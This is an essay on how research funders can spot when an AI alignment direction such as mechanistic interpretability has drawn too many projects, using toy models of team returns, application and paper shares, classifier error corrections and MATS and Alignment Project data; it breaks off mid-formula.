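# Early indicators that a funded alignment direction has become oversubscribed

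## What it means for a research direction to be oversubscribed

A research direction is oversubscribed when the next project in it would add less than the best unfunded project elsewhere. A direction is a line of research narrow enough that its projects share a question and a family of methods. AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. Governments, charities and AI companies pay for much of this work through funding calls, fellowships and prizes that name a direction. These programs draw researchers to the named direction, which is what funders want until it becomes oversubscribed.

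Mechanistic interpretability, which has drawn a surge of researchers, is a useful example. Researchers in the field try to work out the internal mechanisms a neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs. The network does this through layers of arithmetic, and training, rather than an engineer, sets most of the numbers in that arithmetic. The mechanisms are hard to work out partly because the network mixes many concepts into the same internal values, called activations. To separate the concepts, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and then to rebuild the original activations from that combination. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the inputs that activate it.

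Whether a direction is oversubscribed depends on the value of the next project, rather than the average one. A direction can be oversubscribed today even if it has produced excellent work and deserved every grant it received. It can also become oversubscribed without changing, because a better opportunity has appeared elsewhere. A project's value depends on what other people are already doing. MATS, a fellowship that places new AI safety researchers with mentors, similarly holds that a mentor's value depends on which other mentors it has chosen.

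### What oversubscription is not

Grant offices use "oversubscribed" in a different sense, to mean that a fund has received more applications than it has money for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications, from which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The low rate shows that applicants wanted more money than AISI had, but it would have been just as low if no two of them had asked the same question. The funded projects range from mathematics and learning theory to economics and cognitive science. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, is an even clearer example of a low success rate that doesn't show crowding in any one direction, because it supports work across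 most of science. Science|Business' *Data corner* (2025) put its success rate for 2025 at 12%, on preliminary figures covering about a third of that year's calls, after proposals to some calls rose by as much as 80%.

Popularity is weak evidence that a research direction is oversubscribed, because researchers often have good reasons to crowd into a topic. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018) describes earlier work by Evans and others, based on millions of papers and patents, on how biomedical scientists choose what to study. Clustering around popular drugs and mechanisms was efficient while a field was young and few ideas had been tested. It became wasteful in mature fields, because researchers retested many ideas that others had already found false in unpublished work. Even then, a popular drug was more likely than a neglected one to prove useful in a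 new context.

A problem can also be neglected even when many people work under its label. The forum post *PSA* argues that few people in AI safety work directly on aligning superintelligent systems, although outsiders often assume that a large part of the field does. Fast growth doesn't show that a direction is oversubscribed either, because a direction that doubles in a year may have gone from far too few researchers to slightly too few.

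### A worked example

Suppose several teams start work on the same problem at the same time, each has an independent 10% chance of solving it, and a second solution adds nothing. The nth team then matters only if the other n−1 teams all fail, so it adds 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) to the chance that someone succeeds. The first team adds 10 percentage points, the tenth 3.9 and the thirtieth 0.5.

Suppose a first team would have a 2% chance of solving an equally important but neglected problem. On the crowded problem, the sixteenth team adds 2.1 percentage points to the chance of a solution and the seventeenth adds 1.9, so the crowded problem is the worse use of funding from the seventeenth team on. If solving the neglected problem were worth twice as much, this would be true from the tenth team on.

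The example also shows why "fund whatever others neglect" is a poor rule. The crowded problem was so much more promising to begin with that it is the better one to fund for the first sixteen teams. The essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues more generally that diminishing returns within each area do not guarantee that the emptier area offers more for the next unit of money.

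Independence is a strong assumption, because real teams tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that their shared method cannot work, and each team has a 20% chance of success if it can. The first team's chance is still 10%, but the nth team now adds 0.1 × 0.8^(n−1), so the switch comes at the ninth team instead of the seventeenth. The total chance of success also can't exceed 50%, however many teams there are.

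Some evidence suggests that shared mistakes matter this much in practice. Wu and colleagues describe a study that checked 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes against a very large automated experiment. Claims from tightly knit groups, where a few scientists had collaborated on several papers, were much less likely to hold up. Those groups read the same literature, used the same methods and employed the same people, so ten of their papers provided much less evidence than ten independent tests.

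Teams can also build on each other's work, which can make adding another team more valuable. Suppose a problem is solved only when two teams have each produced a piece of the answer, and each team has a 10% chance of producing one. One team alone can't solve it. The amount each further team adds to the chance of a solution rises until the tenth and eleventh teams, then falls, and drops below 2 percentage points only at the twenty-sixth.

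| Team | Independent teams | Shared method may be flawed | Two pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 5th | 6.6 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 10th | 3.9 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 17th | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 30th | 0.5 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Worse buy than the neglected problem from | 17th team | 9th team | 26th team |

*Percentage points that each team adds to the chance of a solution.*

So seventeen teams could be too many, far too many or too few, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Sharing everything as early as possible isn't always best either. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who can join or leave a race at each stage of a problem. In one example, two microbiologists work on a two-stage problem. If whoever solves the first stage publishes it immediately, the weaker scientist drops out because the second stage isn't worth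 entering. Social welfare is then 51.03 on the model's scale, compared with 55.28 when neither can publish until the whole problem is solved.

A direction usually contains many problems, some easy and some hard. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that fields made up of many disparate problems follow a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of resources brings roughly the same gain. Under that rule, the hundredth unit of effort is worth about 1% of the first, compared with about 0.003% for the hundredth team in the example of independent teams working on a single problem. A direction with a steady supply of distinct questions can therefore absorb many more projects than one in which everyone is pursuing the same result.

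### Why researchers overshoot

Researchers can keep joining a crowded direction after it has enough teams, because a team's own reward falls more slowly than its contribution. *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2022) studies researchers who choose projects to maximise their credit. It shows that when everyone who succeeds at a project splits the credit equally, the resulting choices are in general not the best for society. Under that rule, if n of the independent teams above work on the crowded problem, each can expect a share of (1 − 0.9^n)/n. The seventeenth team expects 4.9% of the credit, well above the 2% it would get from the neglected problem, so it joins. So does every team up to the forty-ninth, although sixteen would have been best for society.

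Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) extended Kleinberg and Oren's model with a penalty for being scooped and found that it reduced the value lost when researchers choose projects out of self-interest. In the worst case for identical researchers, the total value falls by a factor of 2 without the penalty and by a factor of less than 1.5 with it.

In the model of Bergstrom and colleagues, too many or too few scientists may join a research race, depending on how the prize compares with the benefit to society and on who bears the costs. Each scientist faces a fixed cost to enter. Their expected prize falls in proportion to the total skill and resources already in the race. The scientist's value to society comes from bringing the solution sooner, and it falls faster, roughly with the square of that total once it is large. A funder that launches a program changes both the prize and the benefit to society.

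### Why a funder needs stand-ins

A funder cannot measure oversubscription directly because it doesn't know the next project's chance of success, the value of that success given everything else under way, or the same two figures for a project that it will never fund and so never see. Cotton-Barratt explained the underlying problem in another essay, on problems of unknown difficulty. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the cost of solving it is also unknown, so there is little basis for the usual comparison of benefits with costs.

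A funder cannot tell from failures alone whether another team is worth funding. Suppose sixteen teams have tried and failed. A seventeenth has a 10% chance of success if those failures were unrelated, but only about 0.5% if all sixteen teams relied on the doubtful shared method. The funder sees the same sixteen failures in both cases, and often sees fewer, because people do not publicize their failures. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2016) model two firms that keep their failures secret, and find that each wastes effort on lines the other has already found fruitless. Academic researchers have less reason for secrecy, but not much more reason to write up a negative result.

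Economists who estimate the returns to research funding face the same problem. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) found the pattern named in their title, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, but a funder cannot tell from this general tendency where one particular direction now stands. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates how much more output the same funds could buy if funders divided them differently among researchers. It mainly considers moving money within five broad fields, such as medicine or the social sciences, because the wider benefits of research probably vary too much between fields for a fair comparison. A funder comparing alignment directions with each other is in a somewhat better position, though nobody has a common unit for their benefits either.

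### The order in which traces appear

A funder can observe the records that researchers leave as they move between directions. Expressions of interest and full applications come first, followed by awards, preprints, conference papers and citations. Sometimes the last record is a team's public announcement that it has given up on the approach.

The timetable in the UK government's *The Alignment Project* had the fund opening on 30 July 2025, with expressions of interest due on 10 September, full applications on 15 October and decisions between 5 and 19 November. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the public announcement of the awards on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the launch. Anyone tracking the direction through published grants was therefore about five months behind AISI, which could see the expressions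 of interest in September.

Papers take much longer than funding decisions, because somebody has to do the research. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, issued a $40 million call for technical AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) promised a reply to each expression of interest within two weeks and a decision within roughly two months of a full proposal. It expected a typical project to last six months to two years. Small programs can move faster. *Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline, for projects of up to six months.

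| Trace | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | 6 weeks after launch (Alignment Project) |
| Full applications | 11 weeks after launch (Alignment Project) |
| Awards | 14 to 16 weeks after launch as planned; almost 7 months until public |
| Preprints | Often 6 months to 2 years after the award, going by project length |
| Conference papers | Later than the preprint, by at least a round of peer review |
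| Citations | Later again, since other researchers must first write papers of their own |
| Public abandonment | No regular delay, and many teams never announce it |

The earliest signs are also the least reliable. Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words and urged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant, so the number of forms it received overstates how many researchers are about to move into the direction. A program may also end after one round, which is too few to show a trend. AISI first said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but later posted a notice on *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar program that year.

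Besides speed, applications have the great advantage of describing work before anyone has paid for it. A funder can compare hundreds of them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model or similar program computes from texts, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Proposals on nearly the same question therefore get similar lists even if they use different words. Wu and colleagues used a related technique to map both collaborations and topics in physics, and found that the range of topics shrank as collaboration between universities grew denser.

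### A rise is what the program paid for

These traces are hard to interpret without a record of what the funder set out to do. A program exists to bring people into a direction, so if applications, papers and citations all rise after the launch, the program has worked. The same rise would appear whether the direction previously had too few researchers or already had enough.

Funders can deliberately steer researchers towards particular topics. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals listed 21 research areas, starred the ones it was most eager to fund and marked others as facing a high bar. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the longer guide to those areas, repeats the marks. Applicants with more than one idea were bound to favour the starred areas, so a jump in work on those topics is weak evidence of crowding.

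In the same call, Open Philanthropy also judged crowding on a finer scale. It starred practical applications of interpretability and invited new ways to find the features inside a network, where it wanted to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders, "currently the most widely studied approach". It wanted more interpretability research, with a smaller proportion devoted to that one method. A funder that counted only papers on interpretability would have missed this distinction.

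## Measuring the direction's share of applications and papers

A direction's share is the fraction of applications, projects or papers in a larger set that belong to it. A funder can compute this indicator first, because applications arrive months before any results and the calculation is a single division. Deciding what counts as part of the direction and which larger set to use is harder. Either decision can change whether the share appears to rise or fall, so a funder should make both before calculating it.

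The funder first defines which work belongs to the direction and records a baseline. It then chooses the larger set of applications and papers from which to calculate the direction's share, classifies the texts, and keeps the rules unchanged afterward.

### Drawing the boundary before launch

A direction's boundary should be clear enough that two people working separately would sort the same application the same way. It needs a definition, examples on each side and rulings on borderline cases. Open Philanthropy did much of this in the guide to its 2025 call, which set eligibility criteria for each research area. One area was "unlearning", which means making a model forget dangerous information, such as how to build a bioweapon. Open Philanthropy warned that its definition was narrower than some researchers'. Applicants had to test whether an adversary with full access to the model's internal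 numbers could recover the information. A project that only taught a model to refuse questions about viruses would fall outside the area, even if the applicants called it unlearning.

The same call shows how hard it is to decide what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Open Philanthropy grouped seven of its 21 areas under "model transparency". One was the search for features inside a network, which almost anyone would count. Another was using simple detectors to flag bad behaviour from a network's activations, which can work even if nobody understands the mechanism. A third was training language models to do more of their reasoning in text, so that people can follow it without examining the network's internals. A funder could defensibly count one of these areas or all seven. It also has to choose whether to count applications, people or money. The first two can differ because Open Philanthropy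 let each applicant submit several expressions of interest.

Researchers who have tried to define AI safety as a whole disagree widely. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It mainly examines whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, but it also breaks safety research down by subfield. Silva counted a paper as safety only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition that included robustness and uncertainty in any kind of model. Of the 1,882 papers they had called safety that Silva matched, only 27.3% met the narrower definition. Silva classified most of the others as "reliability" or general machine learning. The two classifications agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

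An even broader boundary can hide a direction entirely. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers from a search that ended in November 2023 and sorted them by the type of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Interpretability had no group of its own, and well-known interpretability papers appear under "lack of monitoring", so a surge of interest in interpretability would have looked like a surge in monitoring.

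### Recording a baseline

The direction's share of applications and papers after launch is hard to interpret without a baseline. The baseline should come from texts written before the program was announced, because researchers start adjusting their plans as soon as they hear about the money. Earlier rounds of the same fund are the best source. The Alignment Project has run only one round, so its baseline would have to come from elsewhere, such as papers from the preceding years or applications to a similar fund.

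Comparing the new share with a single earlier period isn't enough if the direction was already growing. A direction that went from 6% to 8% to 10% of applications over three rounds would probably have reached about 12% in the fourth even without a program. The relevant measure is the difference between the actual share and that projection.

Several earlier rounds also show how much the share varies by chance. If applicants choose their topics independently, the standard error of a share p among n applications is √(p(1−p)/n). For a direction with 10% of 800 applications, that is about one percentage point, so a difference of less than three points between two rounds of that size could easily be due to chance. The share is much noisier in small programs. If 44% of the people in a 63-place fellowship work on one topic, the underlying interest could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 57%.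 The true uncertainty is larger than these figures because applicants do not choose independently. For example, one laboratory may send five proposals on the same idea.

### Choosing what to divide by

Raw counts are misleading when the whole field is growing. ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 19,525 submissions for its 2026 meeting, up 68% from 11,603 the year before (ICLR, 2026). A direction whose submissions rose by 50% in that time would have had a smaller share of the total.

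Dividing by a larger set solves this problem, but more than one set is reasonable, and different sets can give opposite answers. Silva found that interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same period, the number of interpretability papers rose from about 19 of 34 safety papers to roughly 417 of 1,282, so the falling share does not show that researchers were leaving.

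| Interpretability papers | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | about 19 | about 417 | 22 times as many |
| Share of safety papers | 55.9% | 32.5% | down by 42% |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.6 times as high |

*Numbers and shares of all papers worked out from Silva's percentages and totals. The group is wider than mechanistic interpretability, whose own papers also multiplied in these years.*

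Safety's share of all accepted papers grew thirteenfold, while interpretability's share of safety papers fell to 0.58 of its earlier level. Multiplying the two gives the roughly 7.6-fold growth in interpretability's share of all accepted papers. Interpretability therefore grew very fast, but more slowly than safety as a whole.

A falling share can be misleading too. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, went from six papers to about eight while its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Silva writes that it almost disappeared, but the people working on it may not have left.

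The right set of papers or applications to compare a direction against depends on the decision. A funder dividing a fixed alignment budget between directions will want the direction's share of safety work, since that is where the competing projects are. A funder worried about drawing people out of the rest of machine learning will want its share of all papers. Neither share replaces the count, because in the simple model of independent teams, the value of the next team depends on how many teams are already working on the problem, not on their share of the field. Twenty times as many interpretability papers could mean that the best questions are running out, even though the share has fallen, but the papers could also be spread over twenty times as many questions.

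These figures also depend on where Silva drew the boundary between safety and reliability. Silva counted research on robustness to deliberately misleading inputs as reliability when it was about narrow image-recognition models, and as safety when it was about language models. Interpretability research, which studies how networks represent things, counted as safety for all models, even toy ones. So when robustness researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, as many did in these years, their work began to count as safety and lowered interpretability's share, without any change in what interpretability researchers were doing.

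This could reverse the trend. Suppose a broader rule that counted all robustness research as safety had added 300 papers in 2020 and 1,500 in 2025. Those numbers are invented, but they aren't outlandish for conferences that accepted almost 7,000 papers in 2020 and over 20,000 in 2025. Interpretability would then have risen from 5.7% of safety papers to 15%.

The starting share is also unreliable because it comes from a small sample, 19 of 34 papers. Silva marks shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 safety papers. A funder would do better to start the series in 2023, when there were 160.

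### Classifying the texts

Searching by keyword is the easiest way to sort texts, and anyone can repeat it, but it makes a lot of mistakes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from well-known papers. This produced 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383, or about one in seven, after reading them. They excluded so many because the search terms were ambiguous. For example, "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two medical images. For a narrow direction, a distinctive phrase such as "sparse autoencoder" will return fewer irrelevant texts, but it will also miss anyone who describes the same method in other words. The count will also rise if applicants adopt the program's vocabulary without changing their work.

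The funder can use a clustering program to group similar texts by their embeddings, which don't depend on exact words. Somebody then reads a sample from each group and names it. The groups depend on the whole collection, so if the program runs again next year with new texts added, the boundaries move, and a direction can gain or lose share because neighbouring groups grew. To avoid this, the funder can cluster the baseline texts once, save the centre of each group, and assign every later text to the nearest saved centre. Texts far from every centre go into a single separate group, and if that group keeps growing, the saved centres are out of date.

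The third method is to have a language model apply the written boundary, as Silva did. An inexpensive model first read the title and abstract of each of the 69,290 papers and classified it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Its instructions were to keep doubtful papers as safety or ethics, because a later step could remove papers included by mistake but could not recover those wrongly excluded. This left 3,172 possible safety papers. A second model then read those with a prompt of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of borderline cases. It scored how central safety was to each paper and chose one main subfield from a list of 19. Of these papers, 2,182 passed. Using the long prompt on only the 3,172 candidates cost about 81% less than using it on every paper.

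Silva checked the labels by running samples through a model from a different company. The two sets of labels matched on 98% of papers for the first step, which decided whether to keep or drop a paper. They matched on 85% for whether safety was central enough, but most papers passed that step, so many of the matches could have happened by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, that step scored 0.46. The broad subfield groups, which matter most for measuring a direction's share, also matched on 85% of papers but scored 0.83, because chance matches are much less likely with seven groups.

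One author then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's own model on 96 of them. This check was useful, but it could not catch papers that both models got wrong, and it did not cover the subfield labels, on which Silva's main argument did not depend. The evidence for the fall from 55.9% to 32.5% is therefore the agreement between two language models.

A funder that uses models to classify texts should also have people label a random sample, including texts on which the models agree, without seeing the models' answers. This matters because small error rates greatly distort the measured share of a small direction. Suppose a direction makes up 2% of all papers, and a classifier catches 90% of its papers but wrongly includes 1% of all others. The measured share is 0.9 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or about 2.8%, and about a third of the papers counted don't belong. If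 the direction doubles to 4%, the measured share rises only to about 4.6%. The funder would measure growth of about 64% when the true figure was 100%.

The human-labelled sample gives estimates of both error rates, and with them the funder can undo the distortion:

true share = (measured share − false inclusion rate) ÷ (catch rate − false inclusion rate)

In the example, (2.78% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives back the 2%. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. New slang, new methods and new kinds of applicant can all change them, so a new sample is needed every round or two.

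### Keeping the rules frozen

Any change to the rules after the series has started can look like a change in the field, so the funder should save the exact wording of the boundary, the prompt, the model version and the code. Silva used models with downloadable weights, which a funder can store itself. A company can update or retire a model that it offers only online. Silva also ran the models at a setting that can give the same paper a different label on a second run. These differences mostly cancel out in a one-off study of thousands of papers, but a funder that tracks a few dozen applications should turn this randomness off, or run each text several times and take the majority answer.

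MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) tracks applicants to five cohorts of the fellowship, but the series breaks at the latest cohort, summer 2026, when MATS replaced separate reviews by each research group with one central review. In the table, the share of applicants with doctoral-level education falls from 28% to 8% in that cohort. But the four levels of education add up to only 75% for that cohort, compared with about 100% for the others. If everyone in the missing quarter had doctoral-level education, the share would have risen to 33%, so the table doesn't show whether it rose or fell.

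The rules for classifying work sometimes have to change, because a list of topics drawn up in 2020 won't fit all the research done in 2026. The funder can then apply the old and new rules to the same round and publish both shares. If the direction's share is 12% under the old rules and 15% under the new ones, readers know that three percentage points of the next reported increase come from the change in rules.

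### How concentrated the whole portfolio is

A share describes only one direction, so a funder who wants to see whether a whole portfolio is narrowing can compute the effective number of topics, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If four topics have a quarter each, the sum is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and the effective number is 4. If one of the four takes 97% and the others 1% each, the effective number falls to about 1.06.

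The winter 2023–24 MATS cohort is a good worked example because the organisers published the proportion of researchers working on each topic and then acted on those figures. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a program with 63 researchers, whom MATS calls scholars. The breakdown by topic is in the comments below it. Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Oversight and control cover ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they could do if they were untrustworthy. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification.

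| Topic | Share of scholars | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 0.1936 |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 0.0324 |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 0.0289 |
| Agent foundations | 8% | 0.0064 |
| Formal verification | 3% | 0.0009 |
| Everything else | 10% | 0.0100 |
| Total | 100% | 0.2722 |

One divided by 0.2722 is about 3.7, so the cohort was about as diverse as one split evenly between three or four topics. How the funder classifies the last 10% of scholars makes little difference, as long as it includes them. Counting each of those scholars as a separate topic would raise the result to about 3.8, while leaving them out would lower it to 3.1.

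Interpretability alone supplies 71% of the total. The index typically reflects mostly the largest topic, so it is very sensitive to whether the list splits that topic up. Silva's safety papers have an effective number of 4.1 when sorted into seven broad groups and 4.9 when sorted into 19 subfields, a small difference given that the second list is almost three times as long. But if Silva had divided interpretability into two equal halves, the figure for the longer list would have risen from 4.9 to 7.0 for the same papers. The effective number is therefore useful for comparing one funder's papers from year to year on the same list, but almost useless for comparing two funders with different lists.

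### What MATS did

Rocket and colleagues judged mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented" at MATS, where it featured in 37% of the scholars' final talks. They planned to reduce its share in the next program and to increase evaluations, oversight and control. The plan for summer 2024 was 35% of scholars on interpretability, 17% on evaluations and 27% on oversight and control. If we count all other topics as one group in each cohort, this would have raised the effective number of topics from 3.3 to 3.7.

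By one rough count, the number of mechanistic interpretability mentors rose from about 8 of 23 to 11 of 39, although a heading in the retrospective describes a decrease. Their share fell from 35% to 28%. Because the program had grown, it could diversify without dropping existing mentors. Counting mentors is also a crude measure, because some take many more scholars than others. Neel Nanda, who mentored in mechanistic interpretability, had 10 of the 63 scholars in the winter cohort, while others had one or two.

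Rocket and colleagues considered what the next mentor would add and how MATS influenced everyone else in the field. The program had around 60 scholars in a field that they put at about 500 technical researchers, so it was large enough to shift the field's balance of topics by accident. They did not compute an index or give a threshold above which a topic counts as over-represented.

In this cohort, the measured share also depends on the unit counted. Interpretability featured in 52% of talks and occupied 44% of scholars, and mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of talks. All three figures describe the same few dozen people in the same winter. A funder that compared one year's 52% of talks with the next year's 35% of scholars would believe it had cut the topic's share by a third, when about half of that drop came from the change of unit.

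### Shares that reflect the program's own choices

A reader who worked in AI policy objected, in the comments on the retrospective, that the program had shaped the cohort's interests. MATS had picked the mentors and the mentors had picked the scholars, so the 44% reflected MATS's choices. The reader pointed to ERA, another fellowship, where two thirds of the fellows were going to work on governance. The two programs had recruited from much the same community in the same year but ended up with very different portfolios.

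I think a direction's share of accepted scholars, like its share of awards, reflects the funder's preferences at least as much as the field's. MATS's own account supports this, since the program chose mentors first and then allocated scholars among them according to how much it thought each mentor's next scholar would add.

Applications are better evidence than acceptances because they come before the funder's choice. MATS collected the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for its next two programs, and interpretability was the most popular topic with both groups, so the selection committee was not the only source of the tilt toward interpretability. But people decide where to apply partly by looking at whom a program accepted last time, so a fellowship known for interpretability will attract people who like it. To learn about the wider field, a funder needs to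 compare its applicants with a group it did not recruit, such as researchers who publish at conferences or applicants to a general fund.

For the same reason, the funder should record each applicant's topic at the first step, before anyone has been rejected. In the 2026 process that MATS (2026) describes, applicants began by choosing between five broad tracks: empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and compute infrastructure. In the empirical track, only about the top 600 applicants reached the stage where they chose particular mentors. The track choice is too coarse, since most interpretability applicants would be counted under "empirical". The mentor choice is specific enough, but MATS had already selected those applicants by score. One extra question on the first form, with a fixed list of about 20 topics, would give cleaner data over time than either choice.

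### Why applications per award mislead

The success rate depends on the budget as much as on the applicants, so a low rate is not a sign of crowding. The number of awards is roughly the budget divided by the typical grant size. If the budget halves and the applications stay the same, the success rate roughly halves too.

This happened to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many individual AI safety researchers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that it accepted 159 of 825 over the following eleven months, or 19.3%, just over half the earlier rate. The fund was short of money for part of that time and raised its bar for funding several times in response. The grants it recommended fell from about $810,000 a month to about $570,000. These figures give no evidence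 that applicants had crowded into one topic.

Even this simple ratio depends on which applications are counted. The fund also published success rates of 50.0% for the first period and 23.7% for the second, which exclude applications it rejected without a full review. Comparing the 37.4% in the first report, which includes them, with the 23.7% in the second would make the fall look much smaller than it was.

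Extra money raises the success rate in the same way. According to AISI, funding for the first round of the Alignment Project rose from about £15 million at launch to £27 million by the time of the awards, as new partners joined. At the same average grant, the original sum would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60, and the success rate for the same applications would have been around 4% instead of 7.5%.

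Success rates for separate topics would be more informative, but they too can mislead. In the MATS winter cohort, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% across mentors. Famous mentors attract more applicants, and mentors with fewer places reject more of them. The work required also affects how many people apply. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on an open research problem and report their findings, which must have put off many people who would have filled in a short form.

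A funder needs to know the direction's share at each stage of selection. If a direction makes up 15% of applications, 15% of the shortlist and 15% of awards, its applicants are about as good as everyone else. If its share of applications climbs from 15% to 30% while its share of the shortlist stays at 15%, reviewers are finding that the newcomers add little. That would be a much stronger sign of oversubscription than either share alone, provided the reviewers weren't told to limit the topic. AISI has all the data it needs to make this calculation for its first round.

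No alignment funder appears to have published a breakdown of applications by research direction. Open Philanthropy defined 21 research areas for its 2025 call and described the call as partly an experiment to learn about demand for funding, but it does not seem to have released a count for each area. The Long-Term Future Fund and AISI have published totals. MATS gives the number of completed applications for each of its last five cohorts, from a low of 878 to 2,210 in 2026, but does not divide them by topic. The closest public record is its chart of the interests of 1,331 applicants in 2024, which covers a single period. For now, outsiders can measure a direction's share only from papers.

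## Telling relabelled work from real entry into the direction

Some of the applications that raise a direction's share are relabelled work, meaning that the applicants describe an existing project in a program's vocabulary without changing the project. For example, a group that has spent years compressing image classifiers can describe that work as a search for "safety-relevant circuits", the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and apply to an interpretability program. If the group is funded, the direction's project count rises even though nobody new is working on its questions.

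Suppose a fund receives 800 applications in each of two rounds, and the number in one direction rises from 80 to 120, or from 10% to 15% of the total. If 30 of the 120 are relabelled and none of the original 80 were, the direction's real share in the second round is 11.25%, and relabelling accounts for three quarters of the apparent growth.

Counting relabelled work as entry can lead a funder to stop funding a direction too soon. In the earlier example of independent teams, a funder that counts 20 teams on the crowded problem would expect the next one to add 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a solution. It would fund the neglected problem instead, where a first team adds 2 points. But if eight of the 20 teams are working on something else under the same label, the next team is the thirteenth and adds 2.8 points.

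Relabelling is still worth tracking because it may be an early sign that the label has become valuable, though a valuable label doesn't by itself show that the direction is oversubscribed. Rewording a proposal can take an afternoon, while moving into a new direction takes months of reading and often new equipment and collaborators. The first people to respond when a program starts to attract attention may therefore be those who only need to reword a proposal. Nobody appears to have measured how far ahead of real entrants they arrive.

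### How researchers respond to targeted money

Researchers can respond to a new program without changing what they study. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, groups their strategies into trying to change the resources around them, finding new ways to acquire resources, using what they have differently, and adapting the content of their research. Only a change of content can bring someone into a new direction. Relabelling fits best as a way of acquiring resources.

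Some researchers do change the content of their work. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, cites evidence that researchers who compete for funding tend to adapt their agendas to programs and avoid risky projects. The biomedical scientists in *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* felt considerable pressure to adapt as money concentrated on fewer specialties, although the effect they described varied widely among them. Reports of pressure don't show how far scientists' work moved, so a funder also needs to measure that distance.

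The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it also issues "requests for applications", which set money aside for topics that NIH has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) scored how similar each request was to a scientist's earlier papers and found that similarity affected who applied far more than money did. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the results, being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

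Myers estimated that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a scientist to a project one standard deviation less similar to their previous work. The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. A typical next project, one standard deviation further away, would be a monkey trial of a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The scientist would need the fourfold increase to be indifferent between the two.

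By comparison, Alignment Project grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million for a whole project, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. If alignment researchers were as reluctant to change direction as biomedical scientists, few would do so for that amount, and we should suspect many applicants from distant fields of changing only how they describe their work.

Alignment researchers are probably less reluctant to change topics than the biomedical scientists Myers studied. Biomedical laboratories routinely buy instruments that cost more than $100,000 each, whereas a lot of alignment research needs only computing, which AISI offers along with the money. NIH staff also told Myers that they used requests for applications to fill gaps in their portfolio, which suggests that scientists already found those topics less attractive. Interpretability was already the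 most popular topic among MATS applicants in 2024, so researchers would have needed less persuading to join a program in it.

Myers's measure has a weakness that matters here, because it compares texts and can't observe the research itself. It gives each topic in a document a weight and adds up the products of the weights for two documents a and b:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(a) × w(b), where w = λ × √(1/f)

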